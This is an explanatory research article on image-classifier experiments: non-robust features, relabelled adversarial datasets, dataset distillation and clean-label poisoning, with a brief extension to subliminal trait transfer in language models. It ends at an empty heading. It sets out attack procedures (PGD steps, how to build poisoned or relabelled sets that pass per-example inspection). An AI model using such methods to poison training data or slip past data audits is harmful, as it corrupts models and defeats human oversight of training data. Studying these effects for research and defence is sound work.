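# Training data that teaches more than it shows: non-robust features, distilled images and clean-label poisoning, and what they imply for language models

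## Background: how a classifier learns from images, and what checking them one by one can show

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning model learns from. People usually check it by opening some of the files and asking whether the labels fit what they see. Between 2018 and 2021, computer-vision researchers built collections of images for which this check gives the wrong answer. Some of these collections train an accurate model even though every image would fail the check, and others corrupt the model without containing any image a person would reject.

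Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, altered photographs imperceptibly and gave them new labels that look wrong to a person. Networks trained on these photographs still classified ordinary ones well. In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Wang, Torralba and colleagues compressed 60,000 images of handwritten digits into ten synthetic pictures that look meaningless to people. A network with known starting weights came close to its usual accuracy after a few training steps on them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed that a single harmless-looking, correctly labelled training image can make a classifier built on an existing network get one chosen test image wrong while its overall performance holds up. Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your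 Data*, a set of MIT lecture notes, describe a later, related result in language models, in which a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from another model with that preference.

### How a network learns from labelled images

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of classes. Most of the experiments use a few public collections. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, according to its home page, *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges. CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton assembled, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small colour pictures in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck. ImageNet has more than 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its labels came largely from crowd workers and human inspection, according to *Deep Convolutional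 Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016).

A classifier turns input numbers into a class through a chain of simple operations, called layers, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax formula exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to give probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the network's answer. The loss measures how bad the network's output is for a given label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

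Training searches for weights that make the average loss over the training set small. It starts from a set of weights called the initialisation, which is usually random. The computer calculates the gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. It repeats this many times, typically using a small batch of images at each step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Its success is usually reported as test accuracy, the share of images outside the training set that the network classifies correctly. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that the organisers of the yearly ImageNet contest released their test images but withheld the labels.

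The initialisation affects the finished network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained ten speech-recognition networks with the same design and procedure, varying only the random starting weights. Averaging their predictions raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% for a single network to 61.1%. Averaging can help only if the networks make different mistakes, so training on the same data had produced different models.

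Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number. The number could measure how furry an image is, or how strongly it contains a faint pattern spread over a thousand pixels. Training can use any feature that helps predict the label, and nothing in the procedure favors a tail or a pair of ears over an equally predictive pattern that nobody would notice.

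A deep network's final features are the activations of its last hidden layer, the numbers it computes just before classifying an image. The classification is a linear decision, in which the network multiplies each activation by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Together, the activations make up the feature space. Computer-vision researchers had been using distance in such a space to approximate how different two pictures look. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this approximation fails, because the network may represent two pictures that no person could tell apart as belonging to different classes.

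### Starting from a trained network, or learning from one

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of a trained network, rather than random weights, and adjusts them with new data. Hinton and colleagues did this with their "specialist" networks for a Google collection of 100 million images. Each specialist began with the weights of a general network and then trained on a mixture, half of it from a group of easily confused classes and half from everything else. Language models are fine-tuned in the same way, but the examples are pairs of prompt and response, and training raises the log-probability of each response given its prompt. The model has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning, so a small dataset may only have to shift what it has learned.

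A second way to reuse a trained network is to use it to label data. In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, often a large one, on a set of inputs. The teacher can supply a hard label, which is a single class, or a soft label, which contains more information because it gives a probability for every class. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good network shown a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot". Likewise, a network may give one handwritten 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, and give another 2 the reverse.

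Probabilities that small barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divided all the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A high T flattens the distribution and raises the small probabilities enough for the student to learn from them. On the MNIST test set, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

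They then removed every 3 from the images the student saw. It still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. Most of its errors came from a bias for the class "3" that was much too low, and after they raised that bias the student got 98.6% of the threes right. They chose the correction that worked best on the test set, which inflates the 98.6% but doesn't affect the 877. In a harsher version, they trained the student only on images of 7s and 8s. Its error rate over all ten digits was then 47.3%, and a similar correction to the biases reduced it to 13.2%. Someone looking through those images would have seen only two digits, because the information about the other eight was in the soft labels.

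### Changes too small to see

Research on images that mislead a network began with inputs to trained models and later turned to training data. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to a test image, called an adversarial perturbation, could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. It named the altered images "adversarial examples". Many of them also fooled other networks, including some trained on different images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines adversarial examples similarly, as inputs that are very close to the originals, look identical to them to a person, and produce a wrong output.

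Since there is no agreed formula for what a person will notice, researchers cap the size of the change. They measure it in one of two ways, usually with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists the limits used by the main public leaderboard for robust models: 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. A change of 8/255 is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

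Changing one pixel's colour values by 8 steps out of 256 has little effect on a classifier, but changing every pixel by that much can have a large one. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A very simple classifier could multiply each number by a weight of +1 or −1 and add up the results. If we raise every value whose weight is +1 by 8/255, or about 0.031, and lower every value whose weight is −1 by the same amount, every change raises the score, and the total shift is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. If the signs of the changes were random, most would cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.031 × √3,072, or 1.7. Matching the signs to the weights therefore makes the shift about 55 times larger, even though each value changes by the same amount.

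Goodfellow and colleagues show more generally that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by ε × m × n. The limit ε stays fixed as n grows, so the score can move further for larger images. They called the effect a kind of "accidental steganography", since a linear model responds to whatever lines up with its weights even when other signals in the image are much stronger. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that real networks, though not linear, behave approximately linearly near a typical image. For virtually any image, a tiny change in the right direction will change a network's answer, while random noise has to be much larger to do so.

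To find that direction in a real network, an attacker uses the same tool as training does. Training holds the images fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss. The attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual test:

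1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed beyond the limit ε, and return to step 2.

In symbols, each round replaces the current image x′ with Π(x′ + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and Π is the pulling back in the fourth step. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 and α to 2 on the 0–255 scale and ran 7 rounds, or 20 for their hardest test. Even a one-step attack cut the accuracy of one of their MNIST networks from 99.2% to 6.4%, although the limit there was 0.3 of the full brightness range, which is enough to be visible. The same routine can push an image towards a class the attacker chooses if that class replaces the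 true label and the step is reversed. Ilyas and colleagues set up their relabelled images as a problem of this kind.

The best defence so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. This makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, published in July 2026, correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images and 75.28% under attack at the 8/255 limit. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% on unaltered images.

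The term "imperceptible" is also imprecise, because changes described that way can still affect what people see. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took the 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 images that fooled their best network and had three members of their own team and GPT-4 classify them. They concluded that 727 no longer recognisably showed the labelled class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The study was small, and the network had undergone adversarial training, which tends to make the resulting attacks more effective on people as well. Subtler changes can fool ordinary networks, but these may affect people too. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that perturbations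 an observer might dismiss as a camera artefact still influence what people perceive.

### What per-example inspection can establish

In per-example inspection, a person or a model judges a dataset by looking at its examples one at a time. This is also common with training data for language models. Syla and Li describe developers who read individual examples, or give a small batch to another language model and ask what traits the texts express.

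Checking examples one by one works for some purposes. An inspector can determine what an image shows and whether a reasonable person would give it that label, or whether a text contains something it should not. An inspector who went through the relabelled images of Ilyas and colleagues would correctly report that the labels do not match the visible objects, but would be wrong to infer that a network could learn nothing useful from them.

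Each training step follows the average of the gradients from many examples, so a push too weak to notice in any one example can dominate the average if it always points the same way. Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes a weight up or down at random by about 1, and also pushes it up by a constant 0.05. Nobody could pick out the 0.05 in a single example. Over the whole set, the random pushes largely cancel and leave a total of about 100, while the constant ones add up to 500. The reasoning is the same as for the 3,072 pixel values, with examples in place of pixels. Syla and Li derive a similar prediction for language models. If the log-probabilities of whole responses have an approximately linear structure, as they assume, many examples that are each weakly correlated with some behaviour can together move a model towards it.

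The sum also depends on which model is being trained. Syla and Li trace a dataset's effect to an interaction between the data, the optimisation procedure and the representations the model already has. Even a perfect description of every example would cover only the data. Wang and colleagues obtained their result with ten digits for one fixed set of starting weights, which nobody could work out by looking at the images.

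## Mislabelled images that train an accurate classifier

Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on altered CIFAR-10 images that all appeared to be mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "frog". The network classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would have given 10%. Their explanation is that each altered dog also contained a faint pattern typical of frogs, which people do not notice, and that the network learned to recognise frogs by this pattern. If they are right, such patterns also occur in ordinary photographs, and networks trained in the usual way rely on them.

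### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f gives a number f(x) for every image x. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look stronger.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it correlates with the label:

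E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

E is the average over the data. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature points to the right class and negative when it points to the wrong one. Reversing the sign of a feature that usually points to the wrong class makes it useful.

A feature is γ-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to every image:

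E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but a negative worst-case average. Suppose a feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 80% of images. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the permitted changes can move its value by at most 0.3, the worst-case average is 0.3 and the feature is robust. If they can move it by 1, the worst-case average is −0.4 and the feature is non-robust. (*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that the attack subtracts a fixed amount like this whenever the feature is linear.) Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on which changes researchers permit, and they choose those changes to approximate what a person would overlook.

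Ordinary training does not account for this. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, the classifier computes a weighted sum of its features, and the loss is minus the average of the label times that sum. Putting weight on any useful feature lowers the loss, and the worst-case average is not in the formula. Adversarial training includes it by computing the loss on the worst permitted version of each image.

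*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, shows how fragile features can give a classifier more accuracy than a robust one. It describes data with one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each mostly noise with a slight lean towards the right class. With 10,000 weak features and a lean of 0.03, each weak feature alone picks the right class about 51% of the time, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. A classifier must therefore use the weak features to exceed 95% accuracy. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the lean of all 10,000, while hardly changing the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on such data any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy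 under attack.

### How to build the relabelled images

To find out whether real photographs contain features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues made training sets in which, as far as they could arrange it, only non-robust features point to the right class. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, in their case a ResNet-50, on the original images and labels.
2. For each image x with true class y, pick a new class t. In one version t is a random class. In another it is always the next class on the list, so that in CIFAR-10 every cat becomes a deer, every dog becomes a frog, and every truck, the last class, becomes an aeroplane.
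3. Among all images within a distance ε of x, search for the one with the lowest loss for the label t under the trained network.
4. Put that image in the new training set with the label t.
5. Train a new network on the new set in the ordinary way, and test it on untouched test images with their true labels.

The third step finds the x′ that minimises L(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. It uses projected gradient descent towards class t, with 100 steps per image. For CIFAR-10, ε is an L2 distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, shifts each by about 0.009, or a little over two levels on the 256-level brightness scale.

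The fixed shift makes every label wrong, but the random version draws from all the classes, including the true one, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its correct label. A picture of a dog is therefore as likely to be labelled "dog" as "ship", and a network that looks only at the visible dog can learn nothing from it.

Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on part of ImageNet because their comparison experiments needed robust networks, which were hard to train on the whole collection. Their subset, Restricted ImageNet, contains the photographs from nine groups of animals, such as dogs, turtles and insects, and treats each group as one class. They set the distance limit to 3 for this dataset.

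Later work has qualified the claim that non-robust features are incomprehensible to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the perturbations that many different networks produce for an image, and recognisable shapes emerged, including a frog. The recognisable parts also misled the networks more than the rest of the perturbation did, even where they covered fewer pixels and involved a smaller total change. So people may in principle be able to understand some of what a network picks up. This would not help someone inspecting the altered files one at a time, because the shapes appear only after averaging across networks.

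### Accuracy on untouched test images

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Relabelled, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Relabelled, fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The networks in the lower two rows did worse than the one trained on the originals, but far better than chance. To guard against overfitting to a much-used test set, Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images for the same ten classes. The network trained on the random version got 55% of those right, and the one trained on the fixed-shift version got 44%.

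The nine groups in Restricted ImageNet are very unequal, with dogs making up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes. If the test set has the same proportions, a classifier that always answers "dog" would score about 58%, which makes 64.4% look less impressive. However, the relabelled data did not favour that answer, because under the fixed shift the most common training label is the class that follows "dog" on the list, and under random relabelling all nine labels are about equally common.

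Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% accuracy with random classes, almost the original figure, but only 33.4% with the fixed shift. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) reports a similar 33.2% for the fixed shift, with a smaller network and a larger distance limit. The effect is real, but its size under the fixed shift depends a good deal on the set-up.

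The result counts against a common view that adversarial examples exploit accidents of a particular trained network. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explain why in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019). Suppose the first network gave a large weight to some pattern that has nothing to do with frogs in real photographs. An attack could add that pattern to photographs of dogs to make the network classify them as frogs. A second network trained on the altered photographs, labelled "frog", would learn to associate the pattern with frogs. That association would not help with unaltered photographs, so the second network would do no better than chance on them. It did much better, so at least some of the perturbations must contain patterns that also distinguish real frogs from other things. Engstrom and colleagues add that they never meant to rule out accidental adversarial examples or to attribute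 the phenomenon to the dataset alone.

### Why the fixed shift is the stricter test

The version with the lower accuracy is the better evidence, because random relabelling leaves a way for visible features to help. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a single feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can move by at most 0.1. That feature is robust. If the new labels are random, it has no correlation with them at first. The attack then moves each image's value by 0.1 towards its new label, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network trained on the result could therefore learn to use a visible feature, and with the correct sign.

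Under the fixed shift, every cat gets the label "dog" and every dog the label "cat", so the visible feature's correlation with the new label is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. A network that relies on this feature will call real cats dogs. It can classify untouched images accurately only if other features outweigh the harm done by the visible ones. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) compared the random version with the fixed shift on CIFAR-10, using a linear classifier restricted to provably robust features. Its accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random version and 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed shift.

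The fixed shift also rules out a case that the definitions allow. Goh pointed out that adding a robust, useful feature to a non-robust, useless one can produce a sum that counts as useful and non-robust, even though everything predictive in it is robust. If the non-robust features of real images were all of this sort, the attack would reverse only the useless part of each sum. The new network would then learn to associate the predictive part with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images.

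Ilyas and colleagues also tested the fixed-shift network against shifted labels, under which the correct answer for a dog is "frog". A network that had learned only from the visible objects would match most of the shifted labels and almost none of the true ones. The actual network matched the true labels on 43.7% of test images and the shifted ones on 16.2%. It did learn something from the visible objects, since only about 6% of its answers would match the shifted labels if its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. But it used the invisible pattern far more, although the objects and the pattern both predicted the training labels.

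In a control experiment, an adversarially trained network produced the perturbations, and everything else stayed the same. Perturbations of this size rarely change such a network's answer, so they should add little that predicts the new class. A network trained on the resulting fixed-shift set got 5.8% of the true labels right and 65.5% of the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible objects, as a person would have. With random classes, training on the robust network's images gave 25.2% accuracy on the true labels, which may well come from faint visible cues like those in the cat and dog example. Small changes combined with wrong labels therefore teach a network the true classes only if the changes contain the features that an ordinary network uses.

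*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) describes a more extreme case. The experimenters altered each CIFAR-10 image towards another class, chosen by a fixed rule, and labelled it as that class. They then removed every picture of a cat before training. The images labelled "cat" were all altered pictures of something else, yet the trained network could classify ordinary photographs of cats. It failed on frogs, because the rule had relabelled cats as "frogs", and without the cats no training image had that label. It tended to call frogs trucks, the label given to the altered frogs. The network had therefore learned to recognise cats from a pattern invisible to people, but had learned to associate the visible features of frogs with the label "truck". The network that made the perturbations had been trained on real cats, and Eric Wallace's reply to the original paper accordingly treats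 such results as a kind of distillation.

### A linear example

A classifier simple enough to work out by hand shows how training on wrong labels can give right answers. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each image consists of 1 + k numbers. One strong feature equals y, and each of k weak features equals 0.1y. The weak features are small, but each predicts the label perfectly. Changing each number by at most 0.2 can flip every weak feature from 0.1y to −0.1y, but can reduce the strong feature only from y to 0.8y.

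We now reverse all the weak features, leave the strong one as it is, and give each image the opposite label, t = −y. With only two classes, this relabelling is the fixed shift. In terms of the new label, the strong feature equals −t and each weak feature equals 0.1t.

Train a linear classifier on these images, starting with all weights at zero and using the simple loss from the definitions, minus the label times the score. One step of gradient descent sets each weight in proportion to the average of the label times the feature. For the strong feature that is t × (−t) = −1, and for each weak one it is t × 0.1t = 0.1. The weights are proportional to

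(−1, 0.1, ..., 0.1)

The classifier has learned to read the strong feature backwards and the weak ones correctly. On an untouched image the strong feature contributes −y to the score and each weak feature contributes 0.1 × 0.1y = 0.01y, so that

score = y(−1 + 0.01k)

The classifier gets every untouched image right once k, the number of weak features, exceeds 100. With 50 weak features the score is −0.5y and every prediction is wrong, while with 200 the score is +y.

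Accuracy on the relabelled images doesn't show whether the classifier will later be always right or always wrong. The score on those images is t(1 + 0.01k), which has the sign of the assigned label for any k, so the classifier fits its training data perfectly in either case. Ilyas and colleagues had a related difficulty with real networks. They could not use images held back from a relabelled set to decide when to stop training, because those images were mislabelled in the same way as the rest, so they reported accuracy at the final step instead.

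The example also shows why random relabelling is easier. If t is random and the weak features are set to 0.1t, the strong feature has no correlation with t and its weight stays at zero. The score on untouched images is then 0.01k · y, which is correct even with only one weak feature.

This example illustrates the idea but does not model the real networks, which build their own features from noisy pixels and respond to them non-linearly. It also depends on limiting the change to each number separately. Reversing k weak features takes an L2 change of 0.2 × √k. At k = 100 that is 2, the same change needed to reverse the strong feature. Under an L2 limit, like the one Ilyas and colleagues used, the strong feature would be no more robust than the weak ones together once there were enough of them to outweigh it.

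Proofs now exist for networks with a hidden layer. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* covers networks with one hidden layer and training images that are at right angles to one another when treated as vectors. Under mild conditions, a network trained on the perturbations learns nearly the same boundary between the classes as one trained on ordinary data, even if each perturbation changes only a few pixels. *Wide Two-Layer Networks Can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano et al., 2024) proves that wide two-layer networks trained on mislabelled adversarial examples make the same predictions as those trained on correctly labelled, unaltered images. These networks are much simpler than a ResNet-50, but they are non-linear, so the effect does not depend on the simplifications of the example above.

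### Images that match a network's feature space

The relabelled sets show that non-robust features are enough to train an accurate classifier. Ilyas and colleagues also removed the non-robust features from a dataset to see whether ordinary training would then produce a robust network.

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones, so "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training image x with label y, the method takes another training image at random and changes it step by step until it is as close as possible to x in the network's feature space. The search minimises ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖, where x′ is the changed image and g(x) is the network's activations for x. The starting image may change by any amount. The resulting image goes into the new set with the label y.

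They chose the starting image without regard to the label y, so that anything left over from it would not help predict y. Only features that the robust network uses should then predict y. This assumes that the search leaves all other features unchanged, which they could not check directly.

They made a second set the same way, but with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The images in this set still look mostly like the random pictures the search started from, so a person would call most of them mislabelled. Crawford and colleagues rebuilt both sets and report that only the images matched to the robust network look related to their labels.

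The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images, without an attack and under attacks of two L2 sizes.

| Training | No attack | Attack of 0.25 | Attack of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images matched to the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
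| Images matched to the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

Networks trained on the two matched sets are similarly accurate on unaltered images, but only training on the set matched to the robust network gives any real robustness. Training was ordinary in both cases and included no attacks, so at least part of a network's vulnerability comes from which features its training data offers. Ilyas and colleagues attacked the more robust network with up to 2,500 steps and with a different loss, and its accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points, so a weak attack does not explain the robustness. The results also held for networks of a different design from the one used for matching, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encode one network's weights, as the images in dataset distillation do.

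Starting the search from random noise made little difference to the set matched to the robust network, which then gave 84.10% accuracy. Accuracy from the set matched to the ordinary network fell sharply, to 45.60%. Ilyas and colleagues suggest this was because the images in that set were too unlike natural photographs.

The network trained on robust-matched images is still much less robust than an adversarially trained one. At the smaller attack size, it got 77% of its own training images right, 62% of new images made the same way and 48% of ordinary test images. So part of the gap is a failure to generalise, and part comes from the difference between the matched images and real ones. Crawford and colleagues found a larger gap with attacks limited by L-infinity size. At 8/255, an adversarially trained network got 61.6% of images right, while one trained ordinarily on the robust-matched images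 got 2.0%.

Crawford and colleagues then looked for the cause by repeating the matching procedure with the network that had learned from robust-matched images. The new images resembled the random starting pictures, much as images matched to an ordinary network do. They should have looked like their labels if the network used robust features, so Crawford and colleagues conclude that it had gone back to non-robust ones. They argue that a robust feature can be built out of many non-robust ones, so a dataset can contain the robust feature without forcing a network to learn it as a whole. A dataset can therefore make some features useless for predicting the label, but it cannot fully determine which of the useful ones a network will use.

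### Which networks learn most from the relabelled images

Non-robust features may explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. Tsipras and colleagues had noted that, in their simple setting, every classifier trained on the same kind of data relies on the same weak features, so reversing those features fools all of them.

This implies that a network design that tends to pick up the same non-robust features as a ResNet-50 should learn well from images that a ResNet-50 altered, and that an ordinarily trained network of that design should be easy to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues tested five designs: VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50. They trained a network of each design on the fixed-shift set and measured its accuracy on unaltered test images. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's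 adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same design (the transfer rate). Accuracies ranged from about 25% to 50% and transfer rates from about 60% to 100%, and designs with higher accuracy had higher transfer rates. The pattern was the same when they counted only cases in which the ordinarily trained network gave the class the attack had aimed for.

Five designs is a small sample, and two of them belong to the same family as the network that made the images. General similarity to a ResNet-50 could raise both numbers without any shared non-robust features. Better evidence comes from changing how well the perturbations transfer while keeping the network design the same. Nakkiran did this in 2019 and found that perturbations built not to transfer do not teach a network the true classes. Crawford and colleagues have since confirmed the result. Their modified attack pushes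 an image towards the class t for one network while pushing it towards its true class for a group of other networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Training on the resulting images gave 11.3% accuracy with random classes and 7.8% with the fixed shift, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for the usual attack.

Crawford and colleagues call these non-transferring examples "adversarial bugs" and found them fragile. After the small random crops, rotations and colour changes common in training, 95.1% of the usual adversarial examples kept their false class, compared with 3.9% of the non-transferring ones, 85.7% of which went back to their true class.

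They also estimated how often the ordinary attack produces each kind of perturbation, by measuring how much each successful example changed the other networks' answers. With changes of at most 1/255, 64% of successful examples barely affected the other networks, which suggests that they relied on quirks of one network. At 8/255 the share was 0.2%, so ordinary attacks of that strength produce mainly the kind of perturbation a new network can learn from. A relabelled set made with the modified attack has the same wrong labels as one made with the ordinary attack and can keep to the same limit on the size of changes, so someone looking through both would have little chance of telling which one trains an accurate classifier.

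## Whether the signal comes from the images or from the model that labelled them

Making a relabelled dataset requires a network that has already learned the task, because the attack uses that network to find which changes make it classify a dog as a frog. A new network trained on the altered images might therefore learn something about real frogs, or it might only learn how the first network behaves. In August 2019 *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, published several comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, with their replies. Gabriel Goh, Eric Wallace and Preetum Nakkiran each contributed experiments relevant to this question.

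### Faint visible cues in the random-label set

Random relabelling lets faint visible cues help a new network, and Goh measured how much they help by using provably robust features. These were the ten class scores of a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Each score is a weighted sum of pixel values, w · x, so changing the image by an L2 distance of r can move the score by at most r × ‖w‖. Goh could therefore prove that the features withstand changes of size 0.25, instead of estimating their robustness by attacking them. Goh then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images, with only those ten scores as input.

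Goh describes the resulting 23.5% accuracy on the random-label set as "out of 88%", but the 88% comes from a different dataset. Ilyas and colleagues got 88% with random labels on Restricted ImageNet and 63.3% on CIFAR-10, which Goh used. (Goh's 44% for the fixed shift is the correct CIFAR-10 figure.) Guessing gives 10%, so robust features can account for 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above chance, or about a quarter. Using 88% would give about a sixth.

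The true share could be larger, because Goh tested only linear features and a deep network might find more. It could also be smaller, because the experiment gave the classifier only robust features, and a ResNet-50 with access to all the features may hardly use the robust ones. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point and said it was one of their reasons for making the fixed-shift set. Goh found no leakage in that set and judged it plausible that non-robust features produce most of the accuracy of models trained on it.

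### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) obtained a similar effect without changing any pixels. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, after which it classified 63.1% of the test images correctly. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new ResNet-18 trained on those images, with the first model's wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the ordinary test images correctly.

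Wallace extended this to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A digit classifier with 99.1% accuracy on MNIST labelled each picture with the digit it found most likely, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained on these labelled pictures classified 91.04% of the MNIST test digits correctly, although it had not been trained on any digits. When Wallace rescaled the clothing pictures to match the mean and variance of the digits, the new network's accuracy rose to 94.5%. Hinton and colleagues had used soft labels to train a student network to recognise digits missing from its training data, but Wallace needed only one class per picture. The classifier and the new network also started from different weights, so the effect did not require the shared initialisation that seems to matter in language models.

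Wallace concludes that these experiments and the original ones are all indirect forms of distillation. Labels from a trained network contain information about that network, and a student trained on them can recover some of it even if every label is wrong. On this view, learning from mislabelled data does not require adversarial perturbations.

Wallace illustrates the idea with 32 points scattered randomly over a square and randomly labelled. A small network learned all 32 labels. He then shifted the points by up to 0.12 in each coordinate so that the network changed its answers, and trained a second network on the shifted points with the new, wrong labels. The second network classified 23 of the 32 original points correctly, where guessing would give about 16. Since the original labels were random, the points had no pattern to learn, so the second network must have recovered part of the first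 network's arbitrary boundary.

In this example, unlike in the image experiments, Wallace tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised. Because the labels were random, neither network could have predicted the label of a new point. The CIFAR-10 test images are new to both networks, so a student that copies its teacher's boundary will do well on them only if the teacher relies on patterns that also hold in new photographs.

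Engstrom and colleagues reply that the students could not have been copying the ResNet-50's weights, because images altered using the ResNet-50 also trained networks of other designs. The students must have learned to respond to the same features, as the original paper had proposed. Engstrom and colleagues add that even ordinary training could be called distillation from the people who labelled the photographs.

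They explain Wallace's mislabelled photographs in the same way. A half-trained network may have learned that frogs often appear against green backgrounds, and so label a horse in a green field "frog". A student that learns from this wrong label to associate green with frogs will still classify some real frogs correctly.

The two sides therefore largely agree about what passes from one network to the other, but their datasets hold the information in different places. In Wallace's sets, the photographs are unaltered and the labels record how the first network classified them. In the relabelled sets, a random draw or a fixed rule chooses the labels, so the information has to be in the altered pixels.

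In a stronger version of the distillation argument, any large enough set of examples labelled in agreement with a network would be enough to reconstruct it, whatever the examples contain. This would undermine the original conclusion. Engstrom and colleagues accept the argument for linear classifiers, where they say that d + 1 labelled points are enough to recover a classifier with d dimensions. Deep networks are much more flexible. Their VC-dimension, the largest number of points that a type of classifier can label in every possible way, is larger than the training set, so two networks can agree on all the training examples and differ elsewhere. Engstrom and colleagues also cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random noise, but their main evidence is Nakkiran's experiment.

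### Perturbations that do not transfer

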